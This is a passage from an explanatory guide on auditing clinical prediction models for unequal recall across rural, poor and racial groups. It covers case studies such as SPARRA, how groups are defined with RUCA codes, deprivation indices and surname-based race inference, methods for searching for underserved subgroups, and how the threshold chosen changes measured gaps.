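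In the first week, 19.3% of urban patients and 19.4% of rural patients were admitted to hospital, so a difference in base rates can't explain why the model found fewer of the rural cases. Rural patients' scores look too low for their true risk, as in the hypothetical health service, but only a calibration check by group could confirm this. Kasturi and colleagues suggest that unequal access to care may have shaped the records, but they did not test this.

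For the six-week model, AUC was also lower for rural patients, so comparing AUCs would have revealed a problem.

Both models may perform differently for people with few medical records. The researchers started with 230,981 patients and excluded everyone whose only record in the network was a positive COVID-19 test. Some of those excluded lived in other states, but others were Indiana residents with no other contact with the network's hospitals.

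### Race and ethnicity

Two of the Indiana researchers, Suranga Kasturi and Shaun Grannis, later co-wrote *Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs* (Vest, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used the missed-case rate as its main measure of fairness. The team surveyed 1,252 primary care patients in Indianapolis about food, housing, money, transport and legal problems, then checked how well four methods identified those needs. One method was a machine learning model that used medical records and neighbourhood data to detect current needs, not forecast future ones.

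The team chose each threshold with Youden's index, which maximizes recall minus the false positive rate. Overall recall ranged from 62% for unstable housing to 79% for financial strain. Either AUC or the missed-case rate differed by race and ethnicity for every need except transport, although race was not an input. The missed-case rate also differed by gender for food and legal problems, and it was highest among the oldest patients for all five needs.

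Vest and colleagues converted every score to a yes or no before they calculated these AUCs, so each ROC curve has a single corner and each AUC is the average of recall and specificity. For food insecurity, recall of 76% and specificity of 65% give the reported 0.70. AUCs calculated this way change with the threshold and add no evidence about ranking beyond recall and specificity, so we cannot tell from them whether a gap comes from the ranking or the cut-off.

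The other methods also had unequal error rates. A screening questionnaire found 96% of patients who lacked reliable access to food, but it missed cases most often among Hispanic patients. A set of hand-written rules missed food and legal problems more often in Hispanic patients than in others. An organisation that replaced its model with a questionnaire would still need to audit the questionnaire.

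The lung cancer study by Gaur and colleagues found a wide recall gap by race in another model, Venkadesh21, which estimates whether a lung nodule is malignant. At 90% specificity, recall was 69% for white participants (95% confidence interval 65% to 73%) and 39% for Black participants (23% to 59%). The estimate for Black participants is based on only 28 malignant scans, of which the model flagged about 11, while the estimate for white participants is based on 530. The intervals do not overlap, so chance probably does not explain the whole gap, but the gap's size is very uncertain. As with Sybil, the available clinical factors did not account for the difference.

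In the suicide study, Josselyn and colleagues found that the recall ratio between racial groups was below 0.60 in three of the four combinations. The model sometimes detected none of the attempts by Black patients. But the primary care test set included only one Black patient with an attempt, so recall could only be 0% or 100%, and the mental health test set included only twelve. The two sets contained 3,698 and 6,105 visits by Black patients, respectively, but a large test set helps little when the event is rare. Recall was also lower for Hispanic patients than for others, with ratios below 0.80 in three combinations, though one of those was 0.79.

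The alcohol study also had a small group, with 20 people who were Hispanic or not white, compared with 131 non-Hispanic white people. Wyant and colleagues found that the AUC was 0.13 lower for the smaller group when the prediction window began immediately. The credible interval ran from 0.06 to 0.22, so the disadvantage could be anywhere from modest to very large.

In the COVID-19 models of 2021, recall differed by race although AUC did not differ significantly. Recall was highest for Black patients, then Hispanic patients, then white patients. First-week admission rates followed the same order, at 33%, 22% and 17%. Black patients who did not go to hospital were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. A single threshold tends to produce this pattern when the event is more common in one group and that group's scores are therefore higher. Precision did not differ significantly, so there was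 no clear sign that flags were less reliable for Black patients.

The diabetes model of the same year had almost equal recall for Hispanic patients (70%) and others (69%), even though the AUCs were 0.87 and 0.82, respectively. An auditor who compared only AUCs would have expected the model to miss a noticeably larger share of the non-Hispanic cases.

### Poverty

In the alcohol study, AUC differed less by poverty than by sex or race. When the prediction window began immediately, AUC was 0.01 lower for the 49 participants with incomes at or below the federal poverty line of $15,060 a year than for the others, and the credible interval included zero. When the window began two weeks later, the gap was 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07).

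However, lapses occurred in 12% of prediction windows for participants below the poverty line and 7% for those above it. If the scores reflected that difference, using the same threshold for everyone could produce higher recall for poorer participants despite their lower AUC.

Liu and colleagues likewise found modestly lower performance for people in deprived areas and for some ethnic minorities, with lower AUCs for South Asian and Black patients. The variation was greatest among men. I², the share of the differences between groups that exceeds what chance would produce, was above 70%. With hundreds of thousands of records, though, chance accounts for very little, so even small differences can produce a high I².

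### SPARRA: good calibration and unequal errors

Scotland's SPARRA score (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year for about 80% of the population. Public Health Scotland calculates the scores monthly, and family doctors use them to plan preventive care. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) audited version 3, which had been in use since 2012.

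The researchers took scores for 4.29 million people on 1 May 2016 and counted an emergency admission or death in the following year as the event. Age, sex and neighbourhood deprivation are inputs to the score, while ethnicity and rurality are not. They calculated error rates at every threshold from 1% to 99%.

| Groups compared | People (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.29 | 0.77 |
| Women, men | 2.34, 1.95 | 0.78, 0.77 |
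| Urban, rural | 3.57, 0.71 | 0.78, 0.76 |
| White, non-white | 2.86, 0.93 | 0.71, 0.70 |
| Most deprived fifth, least deprived fifth | 0.92, 0.80 | 0.77, 0.77 |

(The supplement's text has a slightly higher AUC for rural residents, but the values on its ROC plot are the ones above.)

The scores were generally well calibrated across the groups, with the largest departures by age and ethnicity, but error rates still differed between groups. Thoma and colleagues use the term "false negative rates", but they calculated the false omission rate, which is the share of people below the threshold who then had an emergency admission or died. They chose it because a doctor seeing a patient with a low-risk score needs to know how reassuring that score is.

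The false omission rate was up to about one percentage point higher for urban residents than for rural residents, depending on the threshold. The rates for men and women differed by less than half a point. The rate was up to about four points higher in the most deprived fifth of areas than in the least deprived fifth. Adjusting for age, sex and deprivation removed much of the difference between urban and rural residents. A quarter of urban residents lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with fewer than 5% of rural residents.

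It would be a mistake to conclude that SPARRA misses a larger share of urban cases. The hypothetical health service shows why. In the version where the rural base rate is 5.2% and the scores are perfectly calibrated, the numbers are:

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 800 | 104 |
| Missed cases | 331 | 62 |
| Everyone unflagged | 6,811 | 1,882 |
| False omission rate | 4.9% | 3.3% |
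| Missed-case rate | 41% | 60% |

At a single threshold, unflagged urban patients can be more likely than unflagged rural patients to have an emergency, even though the model misses a larger share of the rural patients who have one. SPARRA's false omission rates alone therefore cannot show whether its recall was lower for urban or rural patients.

The higher false omission rate in deprived areas probably has a simple cause. People there tended to have higher SPARRA scores, so more of those below a threshold were likely to be close to it. The errors among flagged people mostly ran the other way. A larger share of flagged people had no event in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived, and in rural areas than in urban ones. (The paper calls this share the false positive rate, but it is one minus precision.)

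The AUCs for white and non-white people are both well below the overall 0.77. Ethnicity was missing for 491,000 people, whose average age was 62, compared with 41 for white and 39 for non-white people. The overall AUC includes comparisons between these older people and everyone else, and age alone may make those pairs easy to rank. The AUCs for the two recorded groups exclude those pairs, which probably explains at least part of the gap. People with missing ethnicity may also be easier to rank against each other.

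There are stronger reasons to distrust the ethnicity results. Public Health Scotland assembled the data from vaccination, hospital and other records, many of them created years after 2016. In these data, 22% of the cohort and 29% of islanders were classed as non-white, compared with about 4% of Scotland's population in the 2011 census. The score also underestimated risk in both recorded groups even though it was well calibrated overall, which suggests that having a recorded ethnicity was itself related to the outcome.

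The researchers also examined why people with scores below 10% were admitted to hospital. Accidents, assaults, self-harm and other external causes made up a larger share of these unexpected admissions than of all admissions. This excess was large among men, people under 25 and people in the most deprived areas, but much smaller among women. Respiratory admissions were generally easier to predict. Some of the difference in errors may therefore come from events that could hardly have been predicted from medical records.

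Thoma and colleagues conclude that the differences do not indicate a fault in the score and that doctors should use the same threshold for every group. If the scores are calibrated, replacing a patient above the threshold with one below it can only reduce the expected number of admissions found. This argument is sound if the goal is to find as many admissions as possible. It does not apply if the score underestimates one group's risk more than another's, or if the goal is to find admissions that care could prevent.

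Public Health Scotland has since developed version 4, which uses more flexible machine learning methods and predicts admissions more accurately. The researchers repeated the audit on it and published the results in an online application. The two versions' scores were broadly similar, but the gaps at a particular threshold may still differ.

### How consistent the pattern is

The COVID-19 and diabetes models allow the most direct test, because their developers compared both AUC and recall across the same groups.

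| Model | Groups | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, one week | Urban, rural | No significant difference | Higher in urban patients |
| COVID-19, six weeks | Urban, rural | Higher in urban patients | Higher in urban patients |
| COVID-19, both | Men, women | Higher in men | Higher in men |
| COVID-19, both | Black, Hispanic, white | No significant difference | Highest in Black patients, lowest in white patients |
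| COVID-19, both | Under 18, 18 to 65, over 65 | Highest in under-18s, lowest in over-65s | Highest in over-65s |
| Diabetes | Women, men | 0.83, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.75 |
| Diabetes | Hispanic, other | 0.87, 0.82 | 0.70, 0.69 |
| Diabetes | 18 to 39, 60 to 79 | 0.87, 0.82 | 0.53, 0.74 |

In only two of the eight rows does the same group clearly have both the higher AUC and the higher recall. In two others, recall differs without a significant difference in AUC, and in three the group with the higher AUC has the lower recall. Both models show this reversal for age. They rank younger people more accurately, perhaps because the few who become seriously ill stand out, but younger people's scores are low, so a smaller share of their cases reaches the threshold.

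No race is always at a disadvantage. Black patients had the highest recall in the COVID-19 models but much lower recall than white patients in lung cancer screening. Women had lower recall than men in both models in the table, but two models are too few to establish a rule. The evidence of lower recall for rural patients comes from a single study.

A group's base rate is a better guide to whether its recall will be higher or lower than the group's identity is. The COVID-19 models had higher recall for men, Black patients and people over 65, all of whom also had higher rates of hospital admission. However, recall was lower for rural patients than for urban patients even though both were admitted at the same rate. This gap is more worrying because base rates don't explain it.

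The size of the recall gap varies even more than its direction. Recall differed by 30 points between Black and white participants in lung cancer screening, by 12 between women and men in the diabetes model, and by one between Hispanic and other patients in that same model. The difference in AUC is a poor guide to the size of the recall gap. In the diabetes model, AUC differed by 0.05 between Hispanic and other patients but by only 0.03 between women and men, who had the larger recall gap.

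## Choosing the groups and getting the data

To check whether a model misses rural or poor patients more often than others, an auditor first has to decide who counts as rural or poor. A loose definition can make a 20-point recall gap look like a 3-point one.

### Attributes the model does not use

The audit needs each person's sex, race, location and income even if the model uses none of them. Removing an attribute from a model's inputs does not remove its influence, because other inputs, such as the number of diagnoses on file, are related to it. The Indianapolis model of social needs did not use race, yet its error rates differed by race. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) gives the example of a stroke model that uses only age, sex and previous strokes. An auditor can still check that model by socioeconomic status if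 somebody has collected the data.

Some patients do not want to provide this data. Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, connect this reluctance to the history of unethical medical research on Black and Native Americans. One sensible precaution is to keep the attributes in a separate file that only the auditors can join to the scores.

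### Sex and race as recorded

Sex is usually the most complete of these attributes. But a field labelled "sex" may contain sex assigned at birth, the sex on a legal document or the gender a patient gave at reception, so the audit should specify which.

Records of race are less reliable. Cowden, Drake and colleagues asked the families of 561 patients at a Kansas City children's hospital system about the child's race and ethnicity, and compared the answers with what registration staff had entered (*Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, 2025). The two matched for about three quarters of the children. They matched for 98% of the children whose families described them only as Black, but for only 35% of those with more than one racial or ethnic identity. Earlier work at the hospital found that staff sometimes guessed because the question felt awkward.

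Recorded race can be much less accurate for small groups. In Florida, hospital records correctly identified 92% of Black mothers but only 28% of American Indian and Alaska Native mothers, according to *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*. Only a quarter of the mothers recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native actually were. Suppose a model's recall were 40% for mothers who actually belong to this group and 60% for everyone else. If the recording errors were unrelated to risk or to the model's scores, recall for mothers recorded in the group would be about 55%, and the measured gap would be about 5 points instead of 20.

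### Rurality

The US Department of Agriculture publishes two widely used classifications of rurality. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural-Urban Continuum Codes* assign each county one of nine codes. Three codes divide metropolitan counties by the population of their metropolitan area, and six divide other counties by how urban they are and whether they border a metropolitan area. These codes are convenient when an auditor knows only a patient's county, but most counties contain both urban and rural places.

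USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural-Urban Commuting Area Codes* (RUCA) classify census tracts, which ideally have about 4,000 residents. The ten main codes depend on the size of the nearest urban area and the share of workers who commute to it. In 2020 the population was distributed like this:

| RUCA codes | Type of place | People (millions) | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Urban areas of 50,000 or more, and their commuter belts | 279.5 | 21% |
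| 4–6 | Urban areas of 10,000 to 49,999, and their commuter belts | 28.2 | 12% |
| 7–9 | Smaller towns, and their commuter belts | 8.2 | 7% |
| 10 | Rural | 19.2 | 60% |

Many analysts combine codes 4 to 10 into a single "rural" group of 55.5 million people, about two thirds of whom live in or around towns. Suppose a model's recall is 40% in code 10 and 60% everywhere else, and the event is equally common everywhere. Recall for the combined group would then be 53%, so a 20-point shortfall in the most rural places would look like a 7-point shortfall across the whole group.

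Auditors also have to decide whether to count codes 3, 6 and 9 as rural. These are the tracts from which 10% to 30% of workers commute to an urban area. Some groupings in the USDA Economic Research Service's *RUCA 2020 Rural Urban Classification Examples* put these tracts with the nearby town or city, and others count them as rural. Counting them as rural increases the rural group from 19.2 to 26.7 million people.

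Even a tract with code 10 can be close to a city. One just north of Columbus, Ohio, has the code because most of its working residents work inside the tract. The Frontier and Remote codes may be more suitable for a model whose errors might depend on distance from a hospital. The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *ERS Publishes Updated Frontier and Remote Area Codes* describes their four levels of remoteness, which are based on population size and travel time. In *Understanding Rural Definitions*, Cromartie (2022) advises choosing a definition by its purpose.

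The audit should also name the edition of the RUCA codes. For 2020, the Census Bureau raised the minimum population of an urban area from 2,500 to 5,000 (or 2,000 homes), so some places changed category only because the definition changed. Patient records often contain a ZIP code but no census tract. The USDA Economic Research Service provides a ZIP code version, which assigns each ZIP code the RUCA code that applies to most of its residents and so misclassifies the rest.

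### Poverty

The most direct measure of poverty compares a household's income with an official poverty line, as the alcohol study did. Health records rarely contain income, and surveys only partly fill the gap. Yang and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of participants in All of Us, a large American research programme, had completed its survey on social circumstances.

Auditors therefore often use a neighbourhood deprivation index, which ranks small areas and gives everyone the rank of the area where they live. The UK government's *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025) rank 33,755 areas, averaging 1,500 residents each, on seven kinds of deprivation. Income and employment each make up 22.5% of the overall index.

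Many poor people live outside poor areas. McCartney, Hoggett and colleagues (2023), in *How well do area-based deprivation indices identify income- and employment-deprived individuals*, checked where people who received income-related benefits lived. The most deprived fifth of areas contained 45% of them in Scotland, 43% in England and 38% in Wales. An audit that compares this fifth with all other areas therefore puts more than half of these people in the better-off group.

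It also puts many people who are not poor in the deprived group. Clelland and Hill (2019), in *Deprivation, Policy and Rurality*, studied Dumfries and Galloway, a largely rural Scottish region of about 150,000 people. Fewer than a quarter of the people in its most deprived fifth of areas were income-deprived, compared with roughly 9% elsewhere. If a model had 40% recall for poor people and 60% for others, and the event were equally common in both groups, recall would be about 55% in the deprived areas and 58% in the rest. An audit by area would then show a gap of about 3 points, although the gap between poor people and others is 20 points.

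In the region's two largest towns, 67% of income-deprived people lived in areas that the same index ranked among the region's most deprived fifth, compared with only 7% in rural areas near towns. But across Scotland's 32 council areas, Clelland and Hill found no strong relationship between rurality and how well the index located poor people.

Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, recalculated this widely used American index and found that it depends almost entirely on income and home values. Its developers do not put its components on a common scale before combining them, so measures in dollars outweigh the others. An expensive city neighbourhood with many poor families can therefore rank as not deprived. *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* found that the Area Deprivation Index and another American index, the Social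 Vulnerability Index, put only 44% of census tracts in the same or an adjacent tenth of the ranking.

Area measures often track health outcomes as closely as individual measures do, according to *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*. But in data on 1.33 million American patients, *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* found little difference in area scores between patients with and without individual social risks. An audit based on an area index should therefore describe its groups as people in deprived areas, not as poor people. If the model predicts illness, an index without health measures is preferable, because otherwise the outcome partly defines the groups.

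Receipt of benefits is another possible marker of poverty, but some poor people do not claim them. In *Closing the SNAP Gap*, Ray (2025) looked for ZIP codes that were among the poorest 30% in the United States but in the lowest 10% for enrolment in SNAP, the federal food benefit. These ZIP codes were mostly rural, so an auditor who used SNAP to identify poverty would overlook many poor rural people.

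### When group data are missing

Dropping people with missing data changes who the audit covers. In the SPARRA audit, people with no recorded ethnicity were over 20 years older on average than the rest. Deprivation data can also be missing. *Neighborhood Deprivation and Days Spent at Home After Fall-Related Hip Fracture* excluded patients from extremely sparsely populated areas because the Area Deprivation Index has no values there. In an audit by poverty, the same exclusion would remove some of the most remote patients.

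A better default is to keep these people as an "unknown" group with its own row in every table. Auditors can then see whether the model performs unusually badly for people with incomplete records, though not whether recall differs by race among them.

Linking to other records can fill some gaps and correct mistakes. In *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People*, Rusk, Chamberlain and colleagues (2025) started with 1,271 people in a Minnesota county who had at least one record of American Indian or Alaska Native race. The researchers read doctors' notes, birth and death certificates, and the records of parents and children, and concluded that 225 people (17.7%) were misclassified. Most of the 225 needed interpreters for languages from outside North America, chiefly from South and Southeast Asia. Between 8% and 23% of the misclassified people smoked in a given year,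 compared with 39% to 47% of the rest, so including the misclassified people would have understated the group's smoking rate. The work took a lot of time, and the team could not link to tribal registries.

If no record of race exists, some analysts infer it from surname and address. The usual method starts with the racial mix of people who have a surname and updates it with the racial mix of the neighbourhood:

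P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Half the people with a particular surname might be Black and half white, in a country with five white people for every Black person. The formula gives a person with this surname a 36% chance of being Black in a neighbourhood with 900 white and 100 Black residents, and an 83% chance in a neighbourhood with 500 of each. An analyst who picks the more likely race will classify everyone with this surname as white in the first neighbourhood and as Black in the second.

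The method therefore tends to miss Black people who live in mostly white areas. It can also misclassify people who took a spouse's surname, and it handles people of more than one race poorly. Because these errors depend on address, the people it classifies as Black disproportionately live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are poorer and the model misses more cases there, the audit will exaggerate the recall gap by race, although random classification errors tend to make the estimated gap smaller.

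Analysts can avoid the forced choice by counting the person in the first neighbourhood as 0.36 of a Black patient and 0.64 of a white one. This gives the right recall only if race is unrelated to having the event or being flagged among people with the same surname and neighbourhood, which is close to assuming the answer the audit is meant to find.

### Combinations of attributes

A model can perform badly for poor rural women without performing noticeably worse for women, rural patients or poor patients as a whole. Suppose half of the 10,000 patients in the urban and rural example are women and 15% are poor, with both groups spread evenly across urban and rural areas. Recall is now 40% for poor rural women and 60% for everyone else.

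| Group | True cases | Recall | Recall for everyone outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 59.4% | 60.0% |
| Rural patients | 200 | 58.5% | 60.0% |
| Poor patients | 150 | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| Poor rural women | 15 | 40.0% | 60.0% |

No single-attribute gap is larger than two points. The combined group shows the problem, but it has only 15 of the 1,000 true cases, so flagging one more or one fewer would change its recall by almost 7 points. Adding five racial categories would divide the patients into 40 groups, many with only a few cases. An auditor can realistically choose a few combinations in advance, ideally ones with a plausible reason for the model to fail, and report the number of cases in each.

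### Searching for badly served groups

Two methods from 2026 search the data for groups instead of relying on a list. One, Neher and Wolfson's unfairness tree, looks for poor calibration by comparing a group's share of the events with its share of the predicted risk. In the original urban and rural example, rural patients had 20% of the admissions (200 of 1,000) but 13% of the predicted admissions (121 of 921), a difference of 7 percentage points.

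For a numerical attribute such as age, the method makes this comparison at every possible cut-off *z* and keeps the largest difference:

T = max over *z* of | (events among people at or below *z*) / (all events) − (predicted risk of the same people) / (all predicted risk) |

The method shuffles the predictions and outcomes among the patients 500 times to see how large T gets by chance. It then splits the patients in two on the attribute with the strongest evidence of a difference and repeats the search within each part. It stops when no attribute passes the significance test or the tree is five levels deep. To search for recall gaps, the method compares a group's share of flagged true cases with its share of all true cases. Rural patients made up 15% of flagged true cases (80 of 549) and 20% of all true cases.

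Neher and Wolfson applied the method to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a trial from the early 1990s. The models had similar AUCs, about 0.78 to 0.82, and were generally well calibrated overall. But one of them underestimated risk in a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for relief and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overestimated risk in a group of 5,993 American patients with less severe signs. Most of the groups combined three or more attributes, so single-attribute tables could easily have missed them. Searches based on calibration, recall and precision produced different groups.

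These results are exploratory. A search that picks the largest gaps will usually overstate them, because some are large partly by chance. Neher and Wolfson checked their groups on patients they had set aside and found that many of the patterns held, especially in groups of at least 50 people. But their simulations tested only the calibration version, so nobody yet knows how often the recall version raises false alarms.

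Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, look for groups of similar people, which they call pockets. They train a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Two people count as similar if they end up on the same final branch of many trees, and a clustering algorithm turns these similarities into pockets. A second set of pockets, based on a linear model, helps catch errors that follow one strong predictor. The researchers then keep the pockets fixed and, in a different set of people, compare average predictions with outcomes in each pocket. They also check whether the error differs between, for example, Black and white patients in the same pocket.

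Modenesi and colleagues' main example is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted costs, and Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients. They used 48,784 synthetic records based on the original data and converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The overall averages nearly matched, at 1.35 predicted and 1.36 observed. But the score underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in a group of sicker patients, a third of the records, and overestimated it in the four healthier groups.

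Across all the records, the score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for white patients. Splitting the records into pockets shows two reasons for this gap. First, 49% of Black patients' records were in the sicker pocket, compared with 33% of white patients', and the score was too low for both races there. Second, within that pocket, the shortfall was 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients than for white patients. A table by race alone would show the overall gap but not the reasons for it.

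The second example is APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. It predicted that 11.0% would die in hospital, but 8.1% did. In a low-risk pocket containing half of the stays, it predicted a death rate of 5.4%, more than twice the actual rate of 2.4%. In a moderate-risk pocket, its prediction was nearly right. Modenesi and colleagues added this analysis after they had already examined the test data, so it too is exploratory.

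A search of the same data quickly runs short of patients. Each comparison required at least 100 patients per group, among other conditions. Only two pockets in the main set had enough data to compare Black and white patients, and neither showed a detectable gap. The researchers could not compare Hispanic and white patients because most of the Hispanic patients came from a few hospitals.

Neither method replaces groups fixed in advance. Sex, race, rurality and poverty matter to patients and the public whether or not an algorithm selects them, and a short list of comparisons produces fewer false alarms than a search through thousands. A search is most useful afterward, for finding groups that nobody thought to list. The unfairness tree suits an audit of recall more directly, because the pocket method checks only calibration. The pocket method is better at distinguishing an error that affects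 everyone in a pocket from one that affects one race more, but in simulations it often missed errors confined to people with a feature unrelated to the outcome.

### The test data

The test data must exclude anyone whose data was used to train the model or in any later step that learns from data, such as choosing a threshold or recalibrating the scores. All of a patient's visits should go on the same side of the split. In the APACHE analysis, Modenesi and colleagues split the data by hospital, which is a stricter test of how a model will perform somewhere new. A group found by a search needs to be confirmed in data not used in that search.

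The data should also be recent, because treatments, recording habits and patients change. GUSTO-I is useful for demonstrating a method, but its patients are from the early 1990s, so it can't be used to measure how a model performs today. An audit of one-year risk needs scores that are at least a year old, which limits how recent the data can be. If the model is already in use, clinicians acting on its flags may also have prevented some of the events it predicted, which makes it appear to overestimate risk. Neher and Wolfson adjust for this by estimating what would have happened without treatment, but the adjustment is reliable only if the records include the reasons some patients were treated and others were not.

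Finally, the test data should come from the population where the model will be used. Researchers around the world build models from the records of intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital. Yang and colleagues found that these patients came from richer and better-educated areas than patients in All of Us. A good result in Boston would be weak evidence of how well a model works in a poor rural county. An auditor may include extra rural patients to get enough true cases, as long as the sampling does not depend on their scores or outcomes. This leaves the expected rural recall unchanged, but the auditor then needs to weight the overall figures so that each group counts according to its real share of the population.

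## Choosing the threshold and the measures that fit the decision

The size of a recall gap depends on the threshold, so an audit should use the threshold that decides who gets flagged in practice. The right threshold depends on what the flag leads to. A clinic can offer dietary advice to people at modest risk because unneeded advice does little harm, but surgery should require a higher risk. If a nurse has time to call only thirty patients, that limit sets the threshold.

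### Setting a threshold by risk

If a service has room for everybody who would benefit, the threshold should be the risk at which the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work this out for ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model. They estimate that 95 in 100 women with a missed cancer would die or become severely ill, compared with 15 in 100 women whose cancer the model catches, so catching it spares 80. Unnecessary surgery seriously harms 5 in 100. For a woman whose risk of cancer is *p*, surgery has an expected benefit of 80*p* and an expected harm of 5(1 − *p*). These are equal at

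threshold = harm of a wrong flag / (harm of a wrong flag + benefit of a correct flag) = 5 / (5 + 80) = 6%

Other people weigh the same harms differently. Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds ranging from 5% to 40% for this operation. Recall depends heavily on that choice. In the data that Wynants and colleagues used, ADNEX had a recall of 98% at a threshold of 6%, 93% at 20% and 76% at 50%. Readers therefore can't interpret a model's recall properly unless the paper also gives the threshold.

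The formula works only if the scores are calibrated. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, show that if a model is calibrated in every group and its errors do the same harm in every group, one threshold is best for all of them, even when recall differs. They assume unlimited places and equally accurate outcome records for everyone. The model was not calibrated for the rural patients whose scores were 0.47 too low. When it predicted a risk of 20% for them, their true risk was 33%.

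### Sharing a fixed number of places

Many services can't help everyone above the chosen risk threshold. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, examine an intensive care unit with only three free beds, where the shortage reduces the model's benefit. Converting surgical beds for the patients at highest risk recovers some of that benefit, but each wrong admission then does more harm.

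When the number of places is fixed, the threshold changes from month to month. If urban scores rise, rural patients lose places even though nothing about them has changed. Suppose the health service in the urban and rural example has 500 places, enough for 5% of its patients. Rural people make up 20% of the patients and 20% of the coming admissions, but they get only 10% of the places.

*Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) divides the number of true cases a model reaches by the number the same places would reach if the service spread them evenly, as a lottery would. A lottery for the 500 places would reach about 50 of the 1,000 people who will be admitted. The model reaches 299, or six times as many. Its recall is 6.6 times what a lottery would give urban patients and 3.6 times what it would give rural ones. The model therefore serves rural patients less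 well than urban patients, but it serves both groups better than a lottery would.

### Youden's index and the 0.5 default

Researchers who have no particular decision in mind often use a statistical rule to choose the threshold. A popular rule is to maximize Youden's index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. This rule implies a judgement about how harmful a missed case is compared with a wrong flag. Finding one more case raises the index by 1 divided by the number of cases, and one more wrong flag lowers it by 1 divided by the number of non-cases. If there are nine non-cases for every case, finding one more case therefore offsets nine more wrong flags.

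Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that this exchange rate changes with the base rate. A developer who applied the rule separately to each group would accept 49 wrong flags to find one case in a group with a base rate of 2%, but only 4 in a group where it is 20%. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist caring more or less about a missed lung cancer depending on the patient's sex, merely because the disease is more common in men. He allows, however, that the index can suit a first screening test for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends people to a doctor.

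The other common choice is a predicted risk of 0.5, the default in much software. It is right only if a wrong flag does exactly as much harm as a correct flag does good. *BCMM*, a paper on predicting how breast tumours respond to treatment, reports its results at 0.5 but notes that real thresholds should reflect the harm done by each kind of error. For rare events, a threshold of 0.5 can miss every case. It caused the Massachusetts suicide model to flag none of the 151 primary care visits that preceded an attempt.

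The urban and rural model gives very different results under the four rules.

| How the service sets the threshold | Predicted risk at the threshold | Patients flagged | Urban recall | Rural recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 9% | 2,830 | 80% | 64% |
| Risk of 20% or more | 20% | 1,340 | 59% | 40% |
| Top 5% of scores | 40% | 500 | 33% | 18% |
| Default of 0.5 | 50% | 320 | 24% | 12% |

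The gap between rural and urban recall, in percentage points, is smallest at a threshold of 0.5. But rural recall there is only half of urban recall, compared with about four fifths at the threshold chosen by Youden's index. Reporting only the difference would make the worst threshold look like the best, so an audit should report recall for both groups.

An audit can be falsely reassuring if it uses a threshold that nobody uses in practice. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) compares racial groups at a threshold of 23%, chosen by Youden's index. The missed-case rate ranges from 37% to 41% across groups, a spread well within the study's 10-point limit. But if the scores roughly follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.69 and a recall of about 61% imply that the model also flags a third of the patients who will not be readmitted. A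 discharge team with too few places for that many patients would need a higher threshold, and the audit does not report recall by race at a higher threshold.

When a model is already in use, the records of whom staff contacted are the best guide to the real threshold, because staff override scores and run out of time. When no threshold is settled, the audit should include a table like the one above, showing recall and the false positive rate for each group at several thresholds. Wynants and colleagues suggest finding the range by asking clinicians for the largest number of wrong flags they would accept to find one true case. An answer of 4 means a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The auditor should fix the range before seeing any results by group, because otherwise it is too easy to choose the threshold with the smallest gap.

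### Which error does the harm

In a programme to prevent type 2 diabetes, the main harm is missing people who need it. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, used data on 477,558 people from the research database UK Biobank to build models that choose people for a course on diet and exercise. The course reduces the risk of diabetes by 58%. Wrongly passing someone over takes away a good chance of avoiding a lifelong disease, which is worse than sending someone to a few evening classes they did not need. The audit should therefore start with recall in each group.

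In these data, about 620 of every 10,000 Asian participants developed diabetes within five years, compared with 430 of every 10,000 Black participants and 200 of every 10,000 white participants. The model without ethnicity underestimated risk among Asian and Black participants, so at the common threshold of 15% it missed people whom the model with ethnicity would have referred.

Recall measures the share of cases that a programme reaches, not the share it prevents. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, explain that the number of true positives is only an upper limit on the number of events a programme can prevent. Recall is a fair basis for comparing subgroups if the programme works equally well in each. Suppose recall is 60% in both urban and rural areas, but the programme prevents half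 of the cases it reaches in urban areas and only a quarter in rural areas, where people have to drive an hour to attend. It then prevents 30% of urban cases and 15% of rural ones, a difference that an audit of recall would miss.

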